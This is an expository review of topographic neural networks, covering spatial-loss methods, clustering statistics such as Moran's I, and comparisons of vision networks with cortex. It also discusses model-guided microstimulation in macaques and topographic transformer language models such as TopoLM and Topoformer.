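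The standard test for clustering compares a map's score with the scores of random layouts, made by shuffling. *ndscape* (2026), which maps ways of splitting a classification problem into two-way choices, randomly reassigns the values to the fixed positions 999 times, counts the *m* shuffles that score at least as high as the real map, and takes (*m* + 1)/1000 as the *p*-value. For a blurred map, the right comparison comes from shuffling the units first and then blurring them, which gives a score of about 0.60 in the example above. Shuffling the values after the blur gives a score near 0, so the test would count the effect of the blur as clustering.

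### Clustered maps of nothing

Moran's *I* does not depend on the overall size of the values. If the left half of the 4 × 4 sheet has *t*-values of 0.1 and the right half −0.1, *I* is still 0.52, although no unit has a detectable preference. Rathi and colleagues ran into this problem with Topoformer-BERT, a version of the Topoformer language model. Its map of nouns against verbs had an *I* of 0.66, although only about one unit in ten was significantly selective.

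In their main analysis, Rathi and colleagues decided against scoring only the values that pass the threshold, because setting the other units to zero creates large uniform areas that inflate the score. This does happen in some maps. If the left half of the 4 × 4 sheet has *t*-values of 5 and the right half is a checkerboard of 2 and −2, *I* is 0.35. A threshold of 3 sets the right half to zero and raises *I* to 0.52. In a completely random map, however, the units that pass the threshold are still scattered at random, so the threshold produces no clustering on average.

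An additional check computes Moran's *I* only within "islands" of significant units and averages over the islands. A map with no significant units then has no score, which is the right result. But a tiny island counts as much as a large one, so the number and size of the islands must be reported too.

### Smoothness that the loss guarantees

A spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike, so a high clustering score partly confirms that training worked. Truong and Hasson make this objection to losses that also push the responses of distant units apart, arguing that these losses make localised clusters a requirement of successful training rather than an emergent property.

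Even a meaningless contrast can produce a clustered map. If neighbouring units correlate at 0.5, distant units are uncorrelated, and researchers divide the stimuli into two classes at random, neighbours' *t*-values will also correlate at about 0.5 over repeated random divisions, because chance differences between the classes affect both units similarly. The map will have a Moran's *I* of around 0.5 on average, with hardly any significant units. A real contrast needs a higher Moran's *I* than this to show that its function in particular clusters.

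A non-topographic baseline, with its units on the same sheet, shows whether the spatial loss produced the clustering, but not whether the clusters are interesting. An untrained network shows how much of the clustering comes from the architecture. In a convolutional network, neighbouring units may already respond to the same part of the image. If the face pictures are brighter in the middle, a group of units that respond to the middle of the image could pass the threshold before any learning. The untrained networks of Margalit and colleagues have random positions as well as random weights, so they don't show how much the prepared layout contributes by itself, as a network with random weights on that layout would.

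It is more informative to measure which functions form patches, and where. Margalit and colleagues test one aspect of this with an overlap score. They divide the sheet into squares 10 mm wide and record the share of units in each square that prefer faces and the share that prefer bodies. They compute the rank correlation ρ between the two shares across squares and define the score as (1 + ρ)/2. The score is 1 if squares with more face units always have more body units, 0.5 if the two shares are unrelated, and 0 if squares with more face units always have fewer body units. The spatial loss has no term for faces or bodies, so a network could have a perfectly smooth map and still fail this test.

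Absolute location is harder to test. In the human brain, face patches lie to the outer side of place patches, but this arrangement is not apparent in the vision model. Margalit and colleagues did not quantify the difference because there is no simple way to match positions on a square sheet to positions on a folded cortex.

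## Maps in vision networks compared with visual cortex

Training with a spatial loss almost always produces some kind of map, but whether it resembles the brain's depends on details such as the number of pinwheels and which category patches are next to each other. Margalit and colleagues checked these details by comparing the fourth layer of their network with macaque V1 and the ninth with human ventral temporal cortex. They matched the layers this way because earlier layers best predict V1 responses and later layers best predict responses in higher areas.

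The researchers trained five ResNet-18 networks, each from different random weights, on ImageNet photographs without labels. They used SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for copies of different pictures.

### Edge angles in the early layer

They first measured how sharply each unit is tuned to edge angle, using circular variance, which is 0 for a unit that responds to a single angle and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all angles. They counted values below 0.6 as sharp tuning. For comparison, they built two self-organising maps, one of hand-picked features such as position, angle and stripe width, and one of the outputs of AlexNet's first layer. Ranges in the table give the lowest and highest values across networks.

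| | Sharply tuned units | Smoothness of edge-angle map | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| Network with spatial loss | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Same network without spatial loss | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Untrained network | 1–3% | 0.03–0.04 | 0 |
| Self-organising map, hand-picked features | none | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Self-organising map, AlexNet features | none | 0.81–0.86 | 0 |

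The network with the spatial loss matches the monkey's map in smoothness, but its pinwheel density is about 30% lower, and lower even than the wallaby's 2.62. The loss also reduces the share of sharply tuned units from close to the monkey's 45% to between a fifth and a third. Margalit and colleagues correctly stress that only their topographic network comes near the monkey on both tuning and smoothness, but its tuning is less sharp than in the network trained without the loss.

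V1 also has a map of spatial frequency, meaning how fine a neuron's preferred stripes are. The map's smoothness was 0.53 in the macaque, 0.38–0.54 in the networks with the spatial loss and 0.23–0.36 in those without. The paper gives the same range and macaque value for colour maps, which may be a mistake.

Similar maps appear in spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. In *TDSNNs* (2025), spiking networks trained for topography had smoother maps of spatial frequency and colour than the same designs trained only on the task.

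### Faces, bodies and places in the late layer

The human data for the late layer came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains detailed fMRI recordings of eight people. The networks were given the same 1,440 greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects that the people saw.

One of the five comparisons ignores location. It measures how similar the selectivity patterns are for each pair of categories, then computes the rank correlation between the resulting table and the human one. The correlation between different people's tables was 0.72–0.75. Networks trained with the spatial loss reached 0.69–0.73, networks trained without it reached 0.65–0.68, and untrained networks reached 0.11–0.14, so most of the agreement comes from training on the task and the spatial loss adds a little.

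The other four comparisons concern the layout. The researchers found no significant difference between the networks and human cortex in the smoothness of the category maps (*p* = 0.30), the number of patches (*p* = 0.99) or their area (*p* = 0.67). The alternative models matched cortex less well. The Interactive Topographic Network of Blauch and colleagues had more than twice as many patches as human cortex, a self-organising map fitted to AlexNet had patches that were too large, and networks without the spatial loss had no clear patches.

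A test with five networks and eight people can miss moderate differences, so finding no difference does not show that the two groups are the same.

The overlap scores for pairs of categories are more informative:

| Overlap score (0.5 = unrelated) | Human cortex | Networks with spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and bodies | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Faces and places | 0.40–0.45 | 0.14–0.26 |

Face units lie near body units in the networks about as often as they do in the brain. Face units are also separated from place units, but much more strictly than in the brain. Networks without the spatial loss show no difference between the face-body and face-place pairs.

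The layout clearly differs from that of human ventral temporal cortex in two ways. The networks have patches for objects, which this part of cortex lacks, and they have one large place patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side.

The late map also depends on the pictures used in training. Training on natural photographs, from ImageNet or a similar collection called ecoset, produced both the V1-like map and the category map, while training on noise and simple artificial patterns produced only the V1-like map. Many kinds of image contain edges, but a network can't form a face patch without pictures from which it can learn to tell faces from other things.

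### How the researchers chose the spatial weight

No anatomical measurement gives the spatial weight, so Margalit and colleagues trained networks at many values and looked for the closest match to the brain:

| Measure | Spatial weight with the closest match |
|---|---|
| Share of sharply tuned units, V1-like layer | Low values |
| Smoothness of edge-angle map, V1-like layer | 0.1 |
| Pinwheel density, V1-like layer | 0.25 |
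| Similarity between categories, late layer | 0.25 |
| Smoothness of category maps, late layer | 0.25 |
| Number of category patches, late layer | 0.25 |

No organised map formed at a weight of zero, and the maps deteriorated at high weights. The researchers conclude that weights between 0.1 and 0.25 reproduce several features of the visual system at once.

The weight of 0.25 was chosen using these same measures, so the match at 0.25 is partly a fit and not a prediction. When one weight can be adjusted freely, a network will usually match at least one brain measurement at some setting. The stronger evidence is that a single setting works reasonably well for most measures in two very different areas. This is still weaker evidence than five independent matches, because some of the measures are correlated. A smoother category map, for example, tends to have clearer patches. A stricter test would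 set the weight using V1 alone and then check the late layer without further adjustment. Because the V1 measures conflict, that test would also need a rule for combining them.

### Predicting responses without using the map

Another test ignores layout and compares only responses, usually by predicting the response of each voxel or neuron from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer. On this test, topographic networks did no better than ordinary ones, and training with or without labels made no difference. Margalit and colleagues suspect that the method is too permissive, because a weighted sum of many units can match a voxel's responses even when no single unit does.

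They therefore paired individual units of the late layer with individual voxels and measured how well each pair's responses to natural photographs agreed. The topographic networks did substantially better than the alternatives on this test, and agreement was highest at a spatial weight of 0.25. This result supports the choice of weight because the test uses different pictures and doesn't depend on where units or voxels are, though the fMRI data come from the same eight people.

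The topographic network may also match the brain data better because of how fMRI measures activity. A voxel combines the activity of many neighbouring neurons, and a spatial loss makes neighbouring units respond similarly. Units trained this way could therefore resemble voxels better without resembling single neurons any better. Pairing the units with individually recorded neurons in the same way could test this.

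*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a method that is more flexible than strict pairs but less flexible than free mixtures. It first finds the strictest set of functions that still accurately maps one real subject's responses onto another's. It then uses only those functions to compare a model with a brain, in both directions. A model does well if its responses map to and from a brain's as well as those of another member of the species would. The evidence from this method also favoured TDANNs as models of the visual system.

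The networks in *TopoNets* scored higher still on the pairing test. As a share of the noise ceiling, the best score that noise in the recordings allows, the agreement was 0.54 for the TDANN, 0.60 for a ResNet-18 trained with TopoLoss and 0.63 for the larger ResNet-50. *TopoNets* also compares the two ResNet-18 models on Brain-Score, a platform that measures how well models predict recordings from several visual areas:

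| Area | TopoLoss network | TDANN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| V2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| V4 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The TopoLoss network scores higher than the TDANN in every area, but by a wide margin only in V2 and inferior temporal cortex. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from TopoLoss, because the networks differ in training task as well as spatial loss. The TopoLoss network was trained to classify objects into 1,000 labelled categories, while the TDANN was trained without labels. The scores also don't test either network's map, since shuffling the positions of its units would leave every score unchanged.

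### Whether the training task matters

Margalit and colleagues argue that a brain-like map needs self-supervised learning as well as the right spatial loss. Networks trained on labels with the same spatial weight of 0.25 had almost no face map and, in the late layer, no category patches. They see this as support for the idea that brains learn by self-supervision, because infants don't receive a category label for everything they see.

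However, the two task losses differ in size, so a spatial weight of 0.25 may not have the same strength in both cases. The networks trained with labels may just have needed a larger spatial weight.

Other networks trained with labels do form category maps. *TopoNets* used the same ResNet-18 design and the same photographs, and found regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes. The face map resembled the body map, with a structural similarity of 0.79, and was opposed to the scene map, at −0.41. Structural similarity compares the local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The maps also separated animals from inanimate things and large objects from small ones.

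Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, trained their All-TNN, a network without shared filters, five times with labels and five times with SimCLR, using the same spatial weight. The resulting maps of edge angle and category were largely similar. The SimCLR networks needed much stronger augmentation of the training images, so the two groups differed in more than the use of labels.

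Sander and Hasson (2026), in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, made the most direct comparison. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a spatial loss that penalises the Euclidean distance between neighbouring units' incoming weights. They trained networks on four objectives:

- cross-entropy, the usual loss for naming categories;
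- a contrastive loss that uses labels to pull pictures of the same class together;
- SimCLR, which uses no labels;
- a contrastive loss that uses labels and also separates animals from inanimate things.

The supervised objectives kept high accuracy and gave smooth maps across the strengths of spatial loss tested. The supervised contrastive objectives also made responses to pictures of the same class more alike than cross-entropy did. So a network trained with labels can still form a map, and contrastive learning works with a spatial loss on weights as well as with one on responses. Because the pictures are small and come in only ten classes, the study can't show whether either objective gives a more brain-like map than the other.

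Sander and Hasson also found that smooth maps appeared only with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Without it, only a few units on the sheet responded. When the spatial loss was strong, training lowered it by shrinking all the weights instead of making neighbouring units' weights point the same way. Shrinking the weights does not lower cosine-based losses such as TopoLoss.

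A stronger spatial loss also made networks that started from different random weights less consistent with each other, so there seem to be many equally good maps. Brains vary too, but face and place regions are in roughly the same position in almost everyone, which random starting weights and smoothness alone would not explain.

### Human errors across the visual field

People see better in some parts of the visual field than in others, and they recognise an object more easily where it usually appears. Because the All-TNN doesn't share filters across locations, Lu and colleagues could test whether it develops similar biases.

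The researchers trained the network on ecoset, which has 565 categories, with spatial loss weights of 1, 10 and 100. Its first layer developed smooth maps of preferred edge angle with pinwheels, and its last layer had clusters for faces, places and tools. In earlier layers, units in the middle of the sheet preferred a wide variety of angles, while the outer parts had larger patches of units that preferred similar angles. The network's design does not favour the middle. When the researchers moved every training image 30 pixels down and to the right, the varied region moved the same way, so it evidently forms where the images carry the most useful information.

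The network's accuracy depends most on its varied regions. With a spatial weight of 10, silencing the quarter of the units in the most varied regions cut accuracy from 36% to 10%, while silencing the quarter in the most uniform regions cut it to 29%. Lu and colleagues compare this to V1, which devotes far more neurons to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field. The resemblance is loose, because the All-TNN has the same number of units everywhere and only their variety differs between regions.

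In the behavioural test, 30 people tried to recognise 80 objects from 16 classes. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 grid positions, followed by a patterned mask that limits further processing. This gave a map of each person's accuracy across the grid for each class. The networks classified similar images. The researchers correlated the accuracy maps of people and networks, and also compared which classes had similar maps in each. The second comparison leaves out biases that all classes share, such as better recognition near the centre.

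| Network | Agreement of accuracy maps | Agreement on differences between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| TDANN trained with labels | 0.085 | −0.002 |
| TDANN trained without labels | −0.077 | 0.112 |
| All-TNN design, no smoothness loss | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, spatial weight 1 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, spatial weight 10 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, spatial weight 100 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
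| All-TNN, spatial weight 10, trained without labels | 0.271 | −0.014 |
| Highest score that noise allows | 0.869 | 0.667 |

The best All-TNN agrees with people more than three times as well as the convolutional network does on accuracy maps, and about nine times as well on differences between classes. The smoothness loss accounts for only part of this improvement. Dropping the shared filters raises agreement on accuracy maps from 0.096 to 0.235, and the loss adds another 0.06 to 0.10. The loss matters more for differences between classes, where a spatial weight of 10 more than doubles agreement, though a weight of 1 doesn't help.

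Even the best networks reach less than two fifths of the ceiling on accuracy maps and less than a third on differences between classes. The training task also affects these scores more than it affected the topographic maps. When trained without labels, the All-TNN keeps most of its agreement on accuracy maps but loses it on differences between classes. Two networks with similar-looking topographic maps can therefore behave quite differently.

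### Layouts that the networks miss

Many kinds of topographic model develop face patches, so finding them is now a fairly easy test. Two studies instead tested whether the networks reproduce larger patterns in the temporal lobe.

In *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023) scanned three macaques and four people to find which of 25 visual features each part of the temporal lobe prefers. The features were extracted from AlexNet's responses to 200,000 photographs. In the monkeys, a coarse gradient ran across the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, and a finer, repeating gradient ran along it, almost at right angles to the first.

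They then trained 63 topographic networks, combining three architectures, seven target curves for how correlation should fall with distance, and three random initialisations. To make the comparison fair, they arranged the units in the shape of the monkey's flattened cortex. The networks developed face patches but not the crossed gradients. Their gradients repeated at a single scale and ran in no particular direction, and every monkey scored higher than all comparable networks on three measures of the pattern. Self-organising maps also failed to reproduce it.

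One likely reason is that the loss depends only on the distance between two units, so it treats all directions on the sheet alike. Only the outline of the sheet could favour one direction, and its effect was apparently too weak. The relative loss of Margalit and colleagues has the same symmetry, though these experiments did not test that loss.

The human maps, by contrast, were largely indistinguishable from the networks' maps. This match is weaker support for the networks than it seems, because the crossed gradients are much fainter in people, so there was less of a pattern to reproduce. Yao and colleagues suggest that the need to recognise tools and letters distorted an older, more regular layout during human evolution, but they did not test this.

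Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, studied the outer surface of the brain as well as the underside. They scanned 18 people who saw faces, bodies, hands and three kinds of object: tools, which can be grasped and used to act on other things; items such as bottles, which can only be grasped; and large things such as buildings, which can't be grasped.

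On the underside of the left hemisphere, the regions for body parts and for objects did not overlap. On its outer surface they did, and the overlap depended on how closely each category is tied to action. Overlap here means the share of the smaller region that lies inside the larger one. It was 0.68 for hands and bodies, and 0.45 for hands and tools, even though hands are animate and tools are not. The region for other graspable objects lay entirely inside the region for tools. The right hemisphere did not show this arrangement.

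They gave the same pictures to five TDANNs and scored overlap as Margalit and colleagues had, with 0.5 meaning no relationship:

| Pair of categories | Overlap score in the TDANNs |
|---|---|
| Body parts with other body parts | 0.68 |
| Objects with other objects | 0.74 |
| Body parts with objects | 0.51 |
| Hands with tools | 0.59 |
| Hands with other graspable objects | 0.59 |

The networks grouped body parts with body parts and objects with objects, much like the underside of the brain, but the division was less sharp. Their score of 0.51 means that the locations of the two groups were unrelated, whereas in the brain the groups were separate. The networks showed no trace of the brain's action-based layout, since hands were no closer to tools than to bottles.

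The missing layout seems to come from what the networks learned, not from the spatial loss. Cortinovis and colleagues compared how similarly the networks responded to different pictures with human ratings of how the pictured things relate to action. The ratings did not match the responses in any layer of the TDANN, or in either of two ordinary ResNet-50 networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise actions in short videos. A spatial loss can only arrange distinctions that a network makes, and none of these networks grouped hands with tools.

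The layout in people may arise because hands and tools often appear together in what we see, or because the brain links them through the experience of using tools. If seeing them together is enough, a network might develop the layout with better training images, but if tool use is necessary, a network trained only on images probably won't. The TDANN was designed to model the ventral visual stream, so this result is more a limit on the model's scope than evidence against the original claims.

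### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

A network's map could be useful even if it is only partly right. Small electrical currents delivered through implanted electrodes excite nearby neurons and can change what an animal perceives. In V1 it is fairly clear where to stimulate, because the cortex is laid out like the visual field. Higher areas have no such guide, so *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a TDANN to choose the sites.

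They worked with two macaques that had grids of electrodes implanted in inferior temporal cortex. The procedure had six steps:

1. Show the monkey 4,000 computer-generated images and record the response at each electrode.
2. Place a simulated electrode grid at many positions on the model's late sheet, and keep the position where its sites respond most like the real electrodes. Each electrode then has a partner in the model. The researchers had 43 trained networks to choose from, trained on different mixtures of image sets.
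3. For each site, generate sequences of seven images that gradually raise or lower that site's response while keeping the other sites' responses fixed.
4. Simulate a current at the site and calculate how the model's choices change.
5. Pick the combinations of site and sequence with the largest predicted change.
6. Deliver the current to the matching electrode in the monkey while it does the same task, and mix in trials without current.

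In the task, the monkey saw an image from the sequence and chose which of the two end images it resembled more. The simulated current changes the activity of a unit at distance *d* by

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\; r_{\max})\; e^{-d/\lambda(I)},$$

where *f* is the number of current pulses per second and γ sets how much each adds to the activity. The baseline *r*<sub>base</sub> is 30 spikes per second, and *r*<sub>max</sub> caps the change at 200. The distance λ grows with the strength of the current *I*, so a stronger current spreads further. At a distance of λ the effect has fallen to 37% of its value at the electrode. This step is the reason for using a topographic model, because a network without positions has no distances over which a current could spread.

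The second of the two experiments allowed candidate sites to lie 1.2 mm apart instead of 1.6 mm, which gave the researchers more sites to choose from. Only the first monkey took part, because the signal from the second monkey's electrodes had become too weak.

| | Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Average shift in the monkey's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, monkey 1 | 0.58 (*p* = 0.024) | Not significantly above zero |
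| Experiment 1, monkey 2 | 0.53 (*p* = 0.019) | Not significantly above zero |
| Experiment 2, monkey 1 | 0.09 (*p* = 0.8) | Above zero (*p* = 0.043, Cohen's *d* = 0.67) |

Cohen's *d* is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, and 0.67 is usually considered a medium to large effect. In the first experiment, the model predicted which combinations would work better, but stimulation did not reliably move the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. In the second, stimulation did move their choices, but the model no longer predicted which combinations would work best. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the failing electrodes, which kept them from running more experiments. The model also tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

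The experiments had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and images, which matters most for the second experiment. The images in each sequence were made to drive the neurons at one electrode, so stimulating that electrode might push the monkey's choices in the right direction whether or not the model had picked it. The experiments also lacked a comparison with a shuffled sheet, which would show whether the map itself contributed anything. Without these controls, the first experiment's correlations are the better evidence for the model, and they account for only about a third of the variation in the effects.

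The researchers also estimated what the stimulation might look like to the animal. They trained a mapping from the model's late-layer activity back to images, then simulated a current in a face-selective patch while the model processed other pictures. In one reconstruction a cat's tail turned into a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably have this effect. Similarly, an epilepsy patient reported seeing faces on top of whatever he was looking at when doctors stimulated a face-selective region of his brain.

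## Fitting the penalty into a transformer language model

In a vision network, the image determines part of the layout. Each unit of a convolutional layer responds to one region of the image, and Margalit and colleagues place it at the matching region of the sheet. A language model instead processes every token in a sequence with the same weights, so no unit corresponds to a particular position in the text.

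Giving each unit a single place on the sheet removes the main obstacle in the vision model, where copies of one filter sit all over the sheet and may need to resemble different neighbours. A transformer also reuses its weights, once per token, but a unit's activations for different tokens count as responses to different inputs. No two places share weights, so any starting layout will do, and the network doesn't have to be trained beforehand to find one. The drawback is that the sheet has no equivalent of the retinotopic map built into a convolutional layer.

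Anatomy is also less useful as a guide for language models than for vision models. Margalit and colleagues matched layers to visual areas and took the sizes of their sheets and neighbourhoods from measurements of cortex. Researchers have not agreed on how to match the layers of a language model to parts of the human language system, so the sheets are all the same size and distances are measured in grid steps.

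The new difficulty is deciding which activations to treat as units. A transformer layer computes queries, keys, values, an attention output, and a feed-forward block's hidden units and output. It adds the attention and feed-forward outputs to the residual stream that all layers share. Researchers have built topographic maps at several of these points.

### Where TopoLM measures smoothness

Rathi and colleagues based TopoLM on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers, twelve attention heads and 768 numbers per token. They widened it to 784 numbers, which fill a 28 × 28 grid. Because 784 does not divide evenly by twelve, they used sixteen heads with 49 numbers each.

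The spatial loss applies to the output of every attention block and every feed-forward block, which gives 24 sheets. It uses each output before the network normalises it (rescales the numbers to a standard range) and adds it to the residual stream, which also contains everything that earlier blocks have added. If the loss applied to the stream itself, a map from an early block would persist there, and later blocks could keep the loss low by adding very little. Using each block's own output means that every block has to form a map.

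An attention block ends with a weight matrix that mixes the results of all its heads. The 784 outputs therefore form one sheet with no boundaries between heads, and the model can use ordinary multi-head attention.

The feed-forward hidden units have no positions. If TopoLM keeps GPT-2's proportions, each feed-forward block has 3,136 hidden units, four times its number of outputs. The spatial loss affects these units only indirectly, through the block's outputs.

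### Why each sheet has its own random layout

The residual stream adds the blocks' outputs element by element, so a given unit has the same index in all 24 outputs. If each unit also had the same location on every sheet, one arrangement could serve the whole network. Rathi and colleagues trained such a model and found that one pattern of noun and verb clusters spread through all the layers. The model could then keep the loss low without a separate map for each sheet.

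The main model therefore uses random positions, assigned before training and different for each sheet. Two units that are neighbours on one sheet then have only about a 1% chance of being neighbours on another.

As a result, the residual stream has no readable map. Suppose that units 17 and 18 are neighbours on one of 24 sheets, where their outputs correlate at 0.8, and are uncorrelated on the other 23. If the outputs of the 24 sheets were independent of each other and equally variable, the summed values of the two units would correlate at only 0.8/24, or about 0.03. If every sheet used the same positions, the summed values could also correlate at 0.8.

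Shuffling makes the 24 maps better evidence, because they can't all be copies of one map. But shuffling doesn't clearly make the model more brain-like, because random positions rule out the kind of alignment between successive areas that the wiring-cost model of Blauch and colleagues produced.

### Neighbourhoods, spatial weight and training

TopoLM uses the halved relative correlation loss. The distance between two units is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations, so a unit's diagonal neighbours are one step away, just like those directly above or beside it.

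Each neighbourhood has a radius of 5, so it is a square of 11 × 11 units, or fewer where it extends past the edge of the sheet. A full square contains 7,260 pairs of units, of which 420 are immediate neighbours, and the whole sheet contains 306,936 pairs. Each training step uses five random neighbourhoods per sheet, which together cover at most 12% of the sheet's pairs.

Rathi and colleagues compute the loss within neighbourhoods partly for speed, but by a rough calculation, comparing every pair of units on every sheet would add less than a tenth to the arithmetic of a training step, even over all the tokens in a batch. Neighbourhoods matter more because they limit the loss to comparing units at most ten steps apart, so a sheet can form several separate clusters with the same function.

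The spatial weight is 2.5 for every sheet. The two parts of the total loss change greatly during training:

| | Start of training (estimated) | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial losses, summed over 24 sheets | 12 | 0.108 |
| The same, times the spatial weight | 30 | 0.27 |
| Task loss | 11 | 3.075 |

The estimates assume that an untrained sheet has a loss of 0.5 and that the untrained model gives equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The size of a loss doesn't directly show how strongly it moves the weights, but the spatial loss evidently became easy to satisfy. It ended at about 0.0045 per sheet, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between similarity and inverse distance.

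The training text was a random sample of 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each batch had 48 texts of 1,024 tokens, so one pass through the sample would take about 200,000 steps. Training took five days on four Nvidia A100 processors and stopped once the loss on held-out text had risen three times in a row. The researchers kept the spatial loss at the same weight when they later fine-tuned TopoLM on other language tasks.

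TopoLM did not use dropout, which Sander and Hasson's weight-smoothed image networks needed to form smooth maps. Its clear maps suggest that a correlation loss doesn't need dropout.

### Which tokens the correlations cover

Each unit on TopoLM's sheet produces one activation per token, so the correlation between two units depends on which tokens are used and whether their activations are averaged. Rathi and colleagues say only that they compute correlations over the input batch. This could mean using all 49,152 tokens, or one value per text, such as the unit's average activation over the text or its activation at the last token.

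Whether correlations are computed over tokens or whole texts affects which units count as similar. A unit that responds to nouns and a unit that responds to verbs are rarely active on the same token, so their correlation over tokens is negative. Averaged over whole texts, both units could be more active in ordinary prose than in tables or lists of numbers, so their correlation could be positive. A loss based on tokens would push the two units apart, while a loss based on whole texts could pull them together.

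The number of values per unit also affects how noisy the correlations are. With 48 values, the correlation between two unrelated units is typically about 0.14 away from zero by chance. With 49,152 independent values, this error would be about 0.005, although it is larger in practice because tokens from the same text are related. TopoLM's very low final loss would be hard to reach with errors of 0.14, which suggests that its correlations are computed over many tokens per text.

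*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* averages its model's activations over two-second windows, which match the time a brain scanner takes to record one image.

### Topoformer: maps from local attention

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024, produce maps without a smoothness loss. They arrange the units inside the attention block on grids and restrict which of them can interact. The full operation is

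$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q M K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\, W_{\text{local}},$$

where *M* and *W*<sub>local</sub> are the two changes to ordinary attention.

The matrix *M* implements an operation called spatial querying. Ordinary attention measures the match between a query and a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and summing the products. Spatial querying instead multiplies each key entry by the sum of a circular pool of query entries around the same grid position. *M* consists of zeros and ones that mark which query entries belong to each pool, and training does not change it.

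To illustrate why this encourages smoothness, suppose that a query has four entries in a row and that each pool contains an entry and its immediate neighbours:

| Query | After pooling |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |

Pooling cancels most of the alternating query and strengthens the smooth one. Queries that vary smoothly across the grid therefore have more influence on which tokens the model attends to, so training favours them. The keys develop a matching arrangement because each key entry is multiplied only by query values pooled from its own part of the grid.

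Spatial querying does not affect the values or the attention output, so the model also uses spatial reweighting. An ordinary attention block ends with a matrix that connects every value unit to every output unit. Spatial reweighting replaces this matrix with *W*<sub>local</sub>, which connects each output unit only to value units within a circle around its grid position. In preliminary experiments, maps needed large positive weights to develop fully, so the weights in *W*<sub>local</sub> start out positive and ten times as large as usual.

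A rough calculation shows why the sign of the starting weights matters. If each output unit on a 20 × 20 grid receives input from the nearest 40 value units, immediate neighbours share about four fifths of their inputs. If the starting weights were random with both signs, the effects of the shared inputs would cancel on average, and neighbours' responses would be uncorrelated. With positive random weights, neighbours would correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 before any training, even if the value units were unrelated to each other. So some of Topoformer's smoothness is built in, as it is in Qian and colleagues' network, which averages neighbouring channels.

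Binhuraib and colleagues first tested spatial querying and spatial reweighting in a network with one layer and 400 units, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Spatial querying alone produced maps in the queries and keys but not in the values or outputs. Adding spatial reweighting produced maps in those too. Accuracy was 83% for an ordinary network, 81% with spatial querying and 75% with both.

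Topoformer-BERT is a sixteen-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Training on books and Wikipedia took 12 hours. The maps were clearest in the keys and queries and weakest in the values.

Topoformer has a single attention head because several heads would each have their own queries and keys, and nothing would determine where one head's map lay relative to another's. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, an ordinary BERT scored 78.1 with several heads and 76.9 with one, while Topoformer-BERT scored 75.3. The single head therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost. TopoLM doesn't need this restriction because it applies its loss after the heads have been combined.

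Topoformer also leaves the feed-forward blocks unordered. Rathi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Topoformer-BERT has no significant map distinguishing nouns from verbs. Attention mainly relates tokens to one another, and the one- or two-word stimuli used for that contrast contain few relations between words. Whole-sentence stimuli did reveal clusters in the same model.

### Smoothing the feed-forward weights

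*TopoNets* applies TopoLoss, the penalty that compares weights with a blurred copy, to the first layer of every feed-forward block in its language models. Earlier work suggested that these blocks store facts about the world, with the first layer recognising a pattern and the second supplying the associated information. *TopoNets* argues that the feed-forward weights hold lasting representations, whereas the attention matrix is transient because the model recomputes it for every input.

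This is a good reason not to smooth the attention matrix, but it doesn't rule out smoothing the rest of the attention block. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are as permanent as those in a feed-forward block, and TopoLoss could act on them in the same way.

Another advantage of the hidden units is that their order in one block doesn't constrain their order in the next, so the model has no shared arrangement to copy and there is no need to shuffle positions as in TopoLM.

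For a vision transformer, *TopoNets* instead smooths the last layer of each feed-forward block. The outputs of that layer are added to the residual stream, so its units share the same order across layers. Unless the researchers shuffled the positions, one pattern could spread through the network, as it did in the unshuffled version of TopoLM.

*TopoNets* trained GPT-Neo-125M on Wikipedia with spatial weights from 1 to 50, and NanoGPT on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with weights from 0.5 to 50. TopoLM was trained on the same amount of text from the same source as NanoGPT, which makes the two easier to compare.

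### Separate sheets and larger models

The three approaches give positions to different parts of the transformer:

| Model | Units with positions | Units without positions |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Attention and feed-forward outputs | Queries, keys, values, feed-forward hidden units |
| Topoformer-BERT | Queries, keys, values, attention outputs | Feed-forward hidden units and outputs |
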